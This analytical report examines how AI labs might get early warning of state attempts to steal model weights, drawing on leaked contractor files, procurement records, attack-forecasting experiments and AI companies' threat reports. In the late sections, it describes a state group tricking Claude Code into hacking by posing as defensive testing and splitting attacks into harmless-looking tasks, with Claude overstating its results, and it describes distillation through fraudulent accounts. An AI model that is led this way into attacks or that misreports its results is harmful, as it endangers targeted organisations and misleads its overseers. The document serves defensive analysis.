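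Job adverts also show capability. In January 2020 Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that exposes Chinese state hackers, published adverts from a set of obscure technology companies on the island of Hainan. The companies had different names but shared contact details, and they advertised for people with offensive hacking skills in nearly identical words. In July 2021 US prosecutors charged three Chinese intelligence officers and a hacker, and named one of the companies, Hainan Xiandun, as a front. The adverts had therefore helped expose a hacking unit 18 months before the charges. But the intrusions in the indictment took place between 2011 and 2018, so the discovery came too late for those victims.

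Talent programmes, which offer money and jobs to experts who move to China, mostly show ongoing interest. A programme advert seeking people who had run a particular lab's training systems would be more informative, but a rival company hiring lawfully might ask for the same experience.

Research papers and patents show what people can do or want to learn. i-SOON held 59 patents, including one for a "special investigative warfare platform", according to HarfangLab. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so patents are a slow source. Papers on stealing models are a poor indicator because Western universities also study the subject, largely to improve defences. A Chinese paper on it is therefore about equally likely whether or not anyone is planning a theft.

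Company registries list owners, directors, addresses and shareholdings. They rarely show intent, and are most useful once an analyst has a name to look up. In August 2026 the FBI disrupted two hacking platforms that US officials linked to a contractor, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. The targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Department of Energy, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (2026). An analyst could search the registry for other companies with the same shareholders as the contractor. If a new company among them began hiring people who know AI storage systems, that could be a sign of preparation for stealing model weights.

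### The i-SOON files

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user began posting i-SOON's files on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The leak contained more than 500 files, including sales brochures, lists of contracts and targets, and employees' chats. The company had 159 employees, 122 of them in Chengdu.

Some of this was already public. i-SOON's website listed police departments across China as customers, and the company was a certified supplier to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. In October 2023 the blog Natto Thoughts examined i-SOON's links to APT41, a well-known hacking group. An AI company could therefore have learned from public sources, four months before the leak, that i-SOON was probably a hacking contractor, but not whom it was about to hack.

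According to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-SOON worked with at least 43 bureaus of the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security. Sometimes a bureau chose the target, and sometimes i-SOON broke in first and then looked for a buyer. HarfangLab found that staff would take a few documents to show clients as samples. Judging by some chats, the company may also have kept dormant access to networks in the hope of finding a customer later. Prosecutors say that i-SOON got into the email server of a large American religious organisation and offered the ministries access to its inboxes, and that at least one ministry was interested and gave further directions.

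This way of working makes early warning much harder. If a contractor broke into an AI lab on speculation and involved officials only when offering them the weights, there might be no tender, order or payment for an analyst to find beforehand.

The prices were also low. Prosecutors say the company charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each hacked inbox. Its price list offered monitoring of one email address for $125,000 a year, or $300,000 for three years, according to Defense One (2024). The company earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from other ministries, as SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* reports. RAND's framework allows up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state group. Stealing a frontier lab's weights would presumably cost far more than hacking an inbox. But a first step, such as reading one engineer's email, might cost less than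 $100,000, which would be hard to notice in a police budget.

HarfangLab compiled every target it could find in the leaked i-SOON files. Most were government bodies, telecoms operators and universities, largely in Asia, along with think tanks and human rights groups. The list includes no AI developers, but this is only weak evidence that i-SOON and its clients had no interest in AI companies. HarfangLab considers it almost certain that there were many more victims, and i-SOON did most of its work before governments began to treat frontier models as strategic assets.

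The leak also gave a poor picture of i-SOON's American targets. The files contained little about the United States, according to *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cyberespionage campaign*, an Associated Press story in Town and Country Today. But the indictment later described deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and attacks on American newspapers and other government departments.

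Even a complete list of past targets would be of limited help. i-SOON competed for small jobs from many agencies, and SentinelOne concludes that such contractors' past targets are not a strong guide to their future ones. According to one chat, an employee broke into a university that wasn't on the target list, and the supervisor dismissed it as an accident.

The files also leaked years after much of the work they describe. They refer to data taken from Nepal Telecom in May 2021. Recorded Future saw signs of that theft in internet traffic the same month, two years and nine months before the leak. The leak did not stop the hackers for long, either. Eleven days after it began, a group linked to i-SOON registered a new web address for a fake Microsoft Outlook login page.

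### Knownsec and rehearsed attacks

Knownsec, a larger and better-known security company in Beijing, runs ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In late October or early November 2025, someone put more than 12,000 of its internal files on GitHub and soon removed them. Few people got copies. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) is based on images of only 65 documents. The security company KELA analysed the larger set in *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak*, but still calls the leak "alleged".

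According to DomainTools, Knownsec's clients were police bureaus, defence research institutes and probably the Ministry of State Security. Its project sheets list a budget, a sponsor and a manager for each project. The most relevant find is a "Key Target Library" of 24,241 organisations in 26 regions, with nearly 379 million internet addresses sorted by sector, including the military, government, telecoms, energy, finance, transport, media and education. DomainTools does not list AI among the sectors, but a library of that size could easily include AI developers under another heading.

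DomainTools calls the library an engine for prioritising foreign targets. Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* gives a less alarming account, comparing ZoomEye to Western products that also map the whole internet. It also cites another researcher's opinion that Knownsec's hacking tools are the kind police forces buy everywhere.

The size of the library supports the calmer reading. It holds an average of more than 15,000 addresses per organisation, too many for anyone to have selected by hand. If they are all IPv4 addresses, they make up about 9% of all IPv4 addresses. An AI lab that found itself in such a library would learn that Knownsec had catalogued its servers, along with those of thousands of other organisations, but almost nothing about any plan to steal from it.

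A shorter spreadsheet is more worrying because it names 80 organisations from which Knownsec had collected data, including three terabytes of call records from the South Korean operator LG U-Plus. A lab listed there would have good reason to think someone had already taken its data. The newest files date from 2023, so this warning too would have come at least two years late.

A third leak came closer to showing preparation. In February 2026, The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* described files from a training platform called Expedition Cloud, on which attackers can practise against copies of real networks. IANS's *China's covert cyber attack platform targets critical infrastructure of neighbouring nations* (2026) quotes the files as referring to China's "main operational opponents". NetAskari's *Critical strike*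 reports that the platform includes templates for copying the infrastructure of "major adversaries in the South China Sea and Indochina Peninsula". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also warned that hackers may rehearse on replicas of a victim's network.

A replica of a target is much stronger evidence than a catalogue entry, because building one takes time and detailed knowledge of the target. A copy of a specific AI lab's storage system on a platform like Expedition Cloud would be among the best documentary indicators of planned weight theft. However, Expedition Cloud concerns infrastructure such as power and transport, and no public file describes a replica of an AI lab. Even a replica would not prove that an attack was coming, since armies also rehearse attacks they never carry out.

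### Firms that sell the analysis

Several private firms sell this kind of research. Strider Technologies, based in Utah, uses public documents to tell companies and governments which of their employees, partners and suppliers have links to foreign states. Its claims should be checked carefully because worry about espionage brings it customers. In *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), Strider reported that at least 162 scientists who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory later worked in China. Public CVs and staff lists are good evidence about careers, but a scientist who moves to China may have stolen nothing.

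Feith's testimony to the House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, cites Strider's count of more than 2,700 Chinese research papers on weaknesses in power grids. Strider considers hundreds of them highly relevant to a possible attack on the American grid. The student in Dalian wrote the kind of paper that such a count would include. Feith gives no comparable count for researchers elsewhere, so it is hard to tell whether 2,700 is a lot for a country with so many engineers.

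Academic studies of Chinese procurement records make narrower claims. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined about 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020, and sorted them by purpose, such as drones, surveillance and maintenance. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used nearly 3,000 award notices from 2023 and 2024 to identify who supplies the military with AI. Both papers explain how the researchers chose their records and that they could not include secret contracts.

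The two studies are useful for early warning mainly because they show what normal military AI purchases look like, a baseline that the count of grid papers lacked. Neither study looked for plans to steal from foreign labs. An analyst could take a suspicious tender from a commercial firm's report and check how rare its wording is in the academic data.

Firms with a commercial interest in security threats can still assess them accurately. HarfangLab, which sells security software, concluded that early reports had exaggerated i-SOON's ability to influence social media. That finding is more persuasive because the company stands to gain when people worry about threats.

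### A tender aimed at foreign AI developers

In an invented example, an analyst finds a procurement notice from a Chinese military research institute offering 1.8 million yuan (about $250,000) for "technical analysis and data acquisition services concerning overseas large-model developers". The institute names five companies, wants the results in six months, and requires bidders to have experience in penetration testing.

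The analyst saves the notice and checks the translation, because "data acquisition" could mean downloading public web pages or stealing files. The analyst confirms in the registry that the institute is real and belongs to the military, then finds that it has bought four studies of foreign technology in three years. None of them required penetration testing, so the notice is somewhat unusual.

The institute may have issued the tender to get a lawful market study of what foreign developers sell and how their models perform. It may be doing defence research, for instance to learn how foreign labs protect their weights and help China protect its own. It may want a contractor to distil the models through customer accounts. Or it may be preparing to steal weights. The analyst gives weight theft only a 2% chance, partly because an institute planning theft would probably avoid a public tender.

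Two more pieces of evidence then appear. An annex to the notice requires the contractor to identify the systems on which the five companies store their models. Later, the institute awards the contract to a company with a record of hacking for the state. The table shows how likely each piece of evidence is under each explanation, and the resulting probabilities. The calculation assumes the two pieces are independent within each explanation.

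| Explanation | Chance at first | Chance of the annex | Chance after the annex | Chance that a hacking contractor wins | Chance after the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market study | 60% | 1% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Defence research | 30% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| Distillation | 8% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Weight theft | 2% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 48% |

The annex raises the chance of weight theft tenfold, but defence research is still three times as likely as theft. The award of the contract to a hacking contractor makes the two equally likely. It also nearly rules out a market study, because a hacking contractor would be a strange choice for one. Defence research remains plausible because hacking contractors also do defensive work.

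Further public documents might show whether the institute was studying defences or planning a theft. If it were studying defences, it would probably also order tests of its own servers, and its staff might publish on the subject. A contractor preparing a theft might rent foreign servers under false names or register web addresses that resemble a lab's login page. Hosting companies and security firms are more likely than a procurement website to provide evidence of that. The five companies could also check whether anyone has been approaching their storage engineers. None of this would easily rule out a plan to steal research ideas, which the table leaves out and which might begin in much the same way.

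### Missing, vague and planted records

Chinese authorities have closed many records to foreigners. In 2023 CNKI, the country's largest database of academic papers, cut foreign universities off from some of its collections. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that officials in Beijing had restricted foreign access to corporate databases because they were alarmed by American think-tank studies based on public Chinese data. Chinese institutions had already become more secretive about who took part in talent programmes after US investigators began to scrutinise them in 2018. Analysts can therefore lose access to open sources by publishing what they find in them.

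Withdrawals also distort the baseline. If a ministry's published AI tenders fall by half, it may be buying less or publishing fewer of its tenders. A notice that disappears soon after a foreign report mentions it could be worth investigating, but officials may have removed it only because the attention embarrassed them.

Even a company's internal records can be too vague to show an outsider what it sold. i-SOON's contract table includes a "data acquisition service" for a company in Shaanxi province at $22,800, according to Defense One. The phrase could describe theft, lawful collection or a software subscription.

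Some material may also be false. HarfangLab found no sign that anyone had altered the i-SOON files, but warns that the leaker could have removed important documents or changed a few, which would be hard to detect. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. HarfangLab's analyst thinks a foreign hacking group is the most likely source, but admits that this opinion has no factual basis. The sales brochures may exaggerate, because i-SOON had a reason to claim break-ins that never happened. A state could also plant a false tender for almost nothing, but a company with years of tax filings, staff and customers is much harder to fake.

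Even when every document is genuine, evidence of a state's ambitions does not show that the state was behind a particular operation. In April 2026 Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had sparked Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, and that the thefts were meant to benefit China's national AI programme. China's AI plan and the thefts were both real, but four months later the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government.

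## Experiments in forecasting cyberattacks from public signals

Analysts who interpret tenders and leaked files by hand seldom learn how often they are right. Researchers have also tried to forecast cyberattacks automatically from tweets, news stories and posts on hacker forums, and they can count their mistakes by checking the forecasts against logs of the attacks that followed. None of the published experiments tried to forecast a theft of model weights. They covered much more ordinary attacks, so their error rates are relevant here only if those rates also hold for weight theft.

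### The CAUSE programme

The largest effort was CAUSE, a research programme run by IARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA's *Cyber-Attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015), a set of slides for potential bidders, describes the aim as forecasting and detecting attacks "hours to weeks earlier than existing methods". Security teams usually notice an attack in its later stages and identify the early signs afterwards. IARPA wanted software that would detect those signs as they appeared, using sources outside the victim's network, such as black-market sales and social media.

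The software had to issue each warning without human help. A warning gave the probability of an attack and, where possible, its type, source, target and date. IARPA planned to send the teams a list of real incidents at participating organisations every month and to score their warnings against it, mainly on two measures:

- Recall is the number of attacks correctly warned of, divided by the number of real attacks.
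- Precision is the number of correct warnings, divided by the number of all warnings.

Recall and precision have to be judged together, because a system that warns of everything will have high recall but poor precision, and one that warns only when it is almost certain will usually have the reverse. In the first phase, IARPA wanted a recall of 50%, with fewer than half of the warnings false. By the third phase it wanted 80%, with fewer than one warning in ten false. For an organisation that suffered 100 attacks, the third-phase target would mean predicting 80 of them with no more than about eight false alarms.

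IARPA also set a goal for average lead time, which rose from two days to five, but it measured lead time from the warning to the first report of the incident. In an example in the slides, an attack happens on 4 August, the software issues a warning on 6 August, and the victim reports the attack on 10 August. The warning counts as having four days of lead time, although it came two days after the attack. IARPA separately measured how long before the attack a warning came, with a final goal of three days.

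IARPA does not appear to have published a final evaluation against these goals. Research began in 2016 and was due to end in March 2019. A month before then, the programme's manager, Robert Rahmer, told Daly (2019) that the volume and tone of social media posts had shown promise but were "weak signals individually". The teams were still working on ways to combine them. Rahmer also said that security staff used a lot of personal judgment when they classified and reported incidents, so even the list of real attacks was partly subjective.

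CAUSE left out much of what an AI company would worry about. The slides exclude insider threats, and Rahmer said the programme didn't measure how sophisticated the attacks were. A team could therefore have met every goal by forecasting crude attacks and missing the few skilled ones.

### Warnings from hacker forums

One of the CAUSE teams published its results in detail in *DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018). The team's system collected posts from more than 400 hacker forums and marketplaces, many of them on the dark web, which ordinary browsers can't reach. It searched the posts for the catalogue numbers of known software flaws, then matched each flaw to the products it affected and to any state hacking groups known to use it.

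The system learned rules from more than 500 past incidents at two companies, a defence contractor nicknamed Armstrong and a financial firm nicknamed Dexter. A typical rule might be that if people on certain forums mention Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, Armstrong has a 40% to 50% chance of receiving a malicious email exactly three days later. The system kept a rule only if this chance was higher than the chance on an average day. Every day it checked the last 24 hours of posts and issued a warning for each rule that applied. A warning counted as correct only if an attack of the predicted type came on the predicted day.

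In July 2017 Armstrong received 24 malicious emails, and DARKMENTION issued 32 warnings of such emails. Ten warnings were correct and 22 were false, a precision of 31%. The other 14 emails had no matching warning, so recall was 42%. Armstrong's security staff would have handled 3.2 warnings for each email correctly predicted.

Almukaynizi and colleagues compared the system with a baseline that issued warnings at random, about as often as attacks had occurred in the past. The table totals their monthly results for Armstrong from July to September 2017.

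| Type of attack | Real attacks | Warnings | Correct | Precision | Recall | Precision of random warnings | Recall of random warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email | 48 | 53 | 16 | 30% | 33% | 32% | 24% |
| Visit to a malicious website | 16 | 45 | 7 | 16% | 44% | 13% | 8% |
| Malware on a company computer | 49 | 76 | 18 | 24% | 37% | 30% | 16% |

Overall, the system caught about twice as many attacks as the random warnings did, but it issued about 2.4 times as many warnings, and a slightly smaller share of them were correct. A random generator that issued as many warnings would probably have closed much of the gap. The paper emphasises F1, which combines precision and recall, and reports average improvements of about 45% and 57% at the two companies. F1 rises when a system gains a lot of recall for a small loss of precision, so part of the improvement may come from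 warning more often.

The comparison is a little unfair to the system because the test counted every warning, whereas a human analyst could have checked the posts behind each one and discarded the weakest warnings. According to the paper, warnings came three days before attacks on average, but the evaluation didn't include lead time, so the precision and recall above can't be assumed to apply to warnings that early.

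### Predicting exploits from Twitter

Other researchers have tried to predict which software flaws attackers will use, but not whom they will attack. Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, collected 287,717 tweets that mentioned catalogued flaws between February 2014 and January 2015. After removing older flaws, they had 5,865 left and found evidence of real attacks on only 77 of them, or 1.3%.

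The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on the words in tweets about software flaws, how widely users shared the tweets, who posted them, and entries in public databases of flaws. At the setting they chose, attackers really used 45% of the flaws it flagged, compared with 1.3% of flaws picked at random. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that attackers used a flaw by about 62, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. An analyst looking for a planned weight theft should expect most indicators to be much weaker.

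The classifier gave a median of two days' notice before the security company Symantec first detected an attack, not before the attack itself. It sometimes did better. In April 2014, it flagged Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, three hours after the first tweet about it. The first known attacks came 21 hours after the flaw became public. For about a fifth of the exploited flaws, the first tweet appeared after Symantec had responded, so no analysis of Twitter could have given early notice.

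The test result is hard to interpret. Symantec had no product for Linux, so some apparent false alarms may have been real attacks it couldn't detect. On the other hand, the researchers mostly trained and tested the classifier on flaws from the same period, so it could learn from events that a real forecaster would not yet have seen. They also excluded zero-day attacks, which use flaws that aren't yet public and which a state determined to steal frontier weights might well use.

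Sabottke and colleagues also simulated interference by an adversary. Random tweets about flaws did little damage, and precision stayed above 50% even after a million. But an adversary who imitated the wording and user profiles of genuine tweets could reduce precision to about 20% with roughly 300,000 messages. At the time, 15,000 basic Twitter accounts cost less than $300. Realistic profiles would cost more, though hardly enough to deter a state.

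### Exploit-prediction scores in use

This second line of research has led to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which security teams now use every day. EPSS gives each published flaw a probability that attackers somewhere will exploit it in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of its inputs, including the flaw's age, the software's maker, online mentions and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes the scores, updates them daily but does not release the underlying data or the model.

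Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, written by the lead developer of EPSS, compares the March 2025 version with a policy of fixing every flaw that has a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. A company following that policy would have to fix about half of all flaws. It would cover 75% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following month (recall), but only 6% of the flaws it fixed would be among those exploited (precision). With EPSS, the company could get roughly the same recall by fixing 6% of all flaws, and precision would rise to 47%. A fifth version followed in June 2026, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes as a 23% improvement.

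Those figures come from the system's developers, and other work is less encouraging. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a test on 28,377 flaws in which one EPSS threshold flagged only 49% of the exploited ones. It also reports that when researchers ranked 600 Microsoft flaws by four scoring systems, only five flaws made every system's top 100. According to *FORGE* (2026), EPSS scores are often low or missing when a severe flaw enters the US government's list of known exploited flaws. That list is itself an imperfect test, because *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes that its dates show when officials listed a flaw, not when attacks began.

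Language models have not yet solved early prediction. *FORGE* cites an evaluation in which language models rated flaws under another scheme, which includes a judgment on whether anyone is exploiting them. The models consistently overrated the danger and agreed poorly with experts. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* cites a test of 72 early-prediction methods and five language models, and advises treating such predictions as uncertain evidence. Models improve so quickly that these results may already understate what the best ones can do. But even a much stronger model would need a record of past outcomes to learn how much weight to give each signal.

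### Whether the results carry over to weight theft

EPSS works as well as it does largely because its developers see attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws a month. They can use each one as a training example and check each month's scores against the next month's attacks. No state theft of frontier model weights has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can train a system on such thefts or measure its precision in predicting them.

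The published error rates would also be much less useful against weight theft because it is rare. Suppose a system watching one AI lab had DARKMENTION's 42% recall and its July 2017 rate of 22 false alarms a month. If a state tried to steal the weights once in five years (an invented rate), the lab would receive 1,320 false alarms in that time and have a 42% chance of one correct warning. Armstrong's warnings were right nearly a third of the time mainly because an attack came on most days.

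Recall would probably fall too. *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data* (Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020), which CAUSE funded, forecast the next day's number of unwanted or malicious emails at Armstrong and at a university research institute. The institute received more than 2,000 a day on average. To imitate a company's filters, the researchers removed the most common and least dangerous kinds first, starting with marketing. Forecasting errors grew as they removed more emails, and grew faster than when they removed emails at random. The emails that carried viruses, which matter most, were the hardest to predict. A state operation that gets past an AI lab's defences would be even rarer than those emails.

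The forum and Twitter experiments also relied on people posting publicly. Criminals advertise stolen data and hacking tools to find buyers, and researchers discuss new flaws as part of their job. A military unit that has its own tools and works only for its government has no reason to post anything.

Even if the theft is rare, the steps towards it need not be. A state group might well begin with a deceptive email or a published flaw, as criminals do, and reuse tools and servers from earlier operations, all of which are common enough to model. DARKMENTION already included a list of the flaws that particular state groups favoured. Tavabi and colleagues found that they could forecast the dangerous emails better when they first forecast the total number of attempts and gave the system that figure, so frequent events can help predict rarer ones. The NSA had probably prepared only for the group's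 usual method when it blocked the malicious email of October 2010.

Forecasts can help a lab prevent break-ins without identifying who plans to attack. Suppose that a lab's file-transfer software has a new flaw with an EPSS score of 40%. The lab should fix it quickly, and the fix will keep out any state group or criminal that relies on that flaw. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, applies a similar approach to whole organisations, forecasting breaches from 258 features of a network that anyone can measure from outside. A lab could use such a forecast to find weaknesses without any evidence about its enemies.

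But the reply is much weaker when applied to detecting a plan. The 40% is the chance that someone will exploit the flaw somewhere in the world, which is almost no evidence about whether a state wants this lab's weights. A tool that many attackers use is easier to model, but its use is weaker evidence about any one of them. A server used by only one group would be much better evidence, and security firms track such servers, but there are far fewer past cases from which to learn what the group does next.

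Researchers could train a system on all known state intrusions into technology companies and treat weight theft as one more case. That would give them perhaps hundreds of examples instead of none. However, most of the details are secret, and the system would learn mainly from operations that went wrong. It would also have to keep up with attackers who change their methods and try to mislead forecasters. *Malware in the Future* (2017), a study that forecast how much malware security analysts would detect, warns that forecasts hold only while conditions stay the same. Its example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches. The estimates were accurate at first but went wrong as Google changed its search engine and news coverage changed what people searched for.

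## What AI companies and security firms observe

The forecasting experiments relied mostly on publicly available material. AI companies and security firms also hold private records that an intelligence agency may never see, including the emails their filters block, the IP addresses that connect to their servers and the questions customers ask AI models.

AI companies and security firms mostly observe attackers researching targets, setting up infrastructure and making their first attempts to get in. They can seldom tell from this who ordered an operation or what the order was. To learn more, they have to link the activity to a known group and consider what that group usually wants.

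| Observation | Who can see it | What may link it to a known group | How reliable the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike web address | Anyone who searches public certificate logs; the company that sold the address | Registration details or hosting that match earlier attacks | Weak for one common feature, good if several rare ones match |
| Attackers' control server | Security firms, hosting companies | Malicious software that contacts it | Good if only one group uses the software |
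| Scan | The target, its cloud provider | The address it comes from | Usually weak |
| Phishing email | The recipient, the email filter's operator | The sender, the attachment, the server it contacts | Often good on whose tools they are, poor on the purpose |
| Prompts to an AI model | The company that runs the model | An email, payment or network address also seen in attacks | Good for a shared email address, weak for language or topic |

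### Web addresses, servers and scans

An attacker who wants an engineer's password may copy the company's login page. The copy needs a convincing web address, such as the company's name with one letter changed, and normally a certificate, a small file that lets browsers connect to the site securely. Issuers publish nearly all new certificates in public logs. The company can search these logs for names that resemble its own, and may find the fake page before the attacker emails anyone a link to it.

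Most web addresses that imitate a famous AI company's will have nothing to do with model weights. Some people register similar names to resell them, and criminals use them to steal customers' card numbers. An address that imitates the page where engineers log in to the storage system is a much better indicator than one that imitates the company's chatbot, because customers have no reason to visit that login page. But attackers can register an address an hour before they use it, which leaves little time to react.

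Attackers also need control servers, which send instructions to malicious software and receive what it collects. Security firms find these servers by running the software on an isolated machine and noting which addresses it contacts. They also scan the internet for machines that respond in the same unusual way as a known control server. Scanning can reveal a server before any victim's computer has contacted it.

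Analysts link new infrastructure to a group by looking for overlaps with its earlier operations. Suppose a fake login page shares a network address with a site that a Chinese group used last year. If a hosting company keeps 5,000 websites at that address, the overlap is almost no evidence of a link. If only those two sites have ever used it, then probably either the same people run both or their operators rent from the same supplier. Attackers often make this easier by reusing infrastructure. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that the users of SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, kept using old control addresses alongside new ones.

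State groups are getting harder to track by their scans. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports a warning from the United States and its allies that Chinese groups such as Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon work through networks of hijacked home and small-office devices. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices. A scan that arrives through a home router looks much like any other scan, and blocking the router does little when the attackers have thousands more. The national security publication Lawfare notes that these networks also give governments something to disrupt. An agency that got inside one might see which targets the attackers were scanning, but an AI company would see only the scans that reached its own servers.

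### Phishing at OpenAI in 2024

SweetSpecter is a suspected China-based hacking group that emerged in 2023. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a "credible source" told the company in May 2024 that the group was sending malicious emails to the work and personal addresses of some OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside it would have seen a list of plausible error messages while the SugarGh0st malware started running in the background. The attackers could then have taken screenshots and copied files.

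OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its existing security had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. The company had stopped the attack but didn't recognise it until an outsider told it. Company filters don't normally cover employees' private email, where the same message might have got through.

The security firm Proofpoint found that an email campaign appeared to target fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading US AI organisation. This is much more informative than a mass mailing, because the attackers had to choose the people and write a message suited to their work, which shows preparation for an attack on that organisation. But the emails don't show whether the attackers wanted weights, research, customer records or a way in, and Proofpoint could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

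The link to China was also fairly weak. It rested partly on traces of the Chinese language in SugarGh0st campaigns, and Proofpoint had no further evidence to strengthen it. The group's record would have given little warning of this attack. OpenAI understood that earlier reports mostly described the group pursuing political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and that nobody had publicly identified it targeting a US AI company before.

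OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that used it too. Their users had asked about flaws in various applications, how to find servers running a vulnerable version of Log4j (widely used software), and how to build internet-wide scanners. They had also asked for help finding ways into a prominent car maker's systems, for attachment names that would get past filters, and for variations on a job recruitment message.

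The prompts were a useful record of how the group worked, and a warning could have helped the car maker. However, none of the examples OpenAI published mentions model weights or an AI lab. OpenAI also found the prompts only because the emails led it to them, so in this case the prompts gave no early warning of the attack on OpenAI.

### Prompts as evidence of planning

Prompts can be informative because people often describe what they are trying to do. A prompt might name a server, the software on it and the files the person wants, whereas a scan shows only that someone is interested in the server. But most questions about hacking come from students, programmers and people who defend networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) accordingly describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

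An invented example shows why it is easier to start with infrastructure and then look at prompts, as OpenAI does, than to search all prompts for suspects. Suppose 10 million people ask a model about computer security in a month, and 50 of them work for state groups preparing thefts. An automated filter that flags 90% of the 50 and 0.1% of the rest will flag 45 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than one flagged user in 200 is an attacker. The company then checks which flagged users connect from addresses that investigators have seen in attacks. If half of the flagged attackers and one in 1,000 of the flagged innocent users do, about 22 attackers and 10 innocent users remain. About 69% of the remaining suspects are attackers, but the check has also excluded half of the attackers the filter flagged.

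Some matches between accounts and known groups are much stronger evidence than others. In another case from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of two groups that security firms called UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. At least one email address had been used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. This is a strong link because unrelated people rarely share an email account. OpenAI also cited the use of Chinese and an interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry as signs of work for Chinese intelligence. These signs are much weaker evidence because many people in the industry speak Chinese and follow Taiwanese chipmakers.

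In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. The human operators chose the targets, and Anthropic estimated that its model Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work. The operators split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests.

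Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and notifying organisations. A list of targets taken from the attackers' prompts would be excellent tactical warning for organisations not yet breached, but any warning came too late for those that already had been. Anthropic did not name the targets, and it is unclear from its account how many were warned before they were breached.

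Several independent security experts were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the lack of technical details, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Others doubted that Claude had done so much of the work independently. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. The missing details are the more serious problem for early warning. Without that evidence, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim, made with high confidence, that the Chinese state was behind the group. Anthropic did not report that the group was after model weights.

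Newer reports cover more attacks but give less detail about each one. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) names five China-linked groups that targeted technology companies more than any other industry. One of them, Murky Panda, affected more than 340 US-based organisations in a single campaign by trying common passwords on many accounts. An attack that broad is poor evidence of a plan against any one company. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, inferred largely from the choice of victims that the attackers wanted AI capabilities. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, the firm judged that the activity "appears driven by" several interests, including access to the technology companies' customers.

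### The distillation campaigns

The fullest public record of foreign organisations trying to acquire frontier AI capabilities without permission concerns distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
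|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its published product plans |

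The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so many of the accounts may not have stood out by volume. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. A single request that the model act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Some prompts asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such explanations are valuable for training another model to reason.

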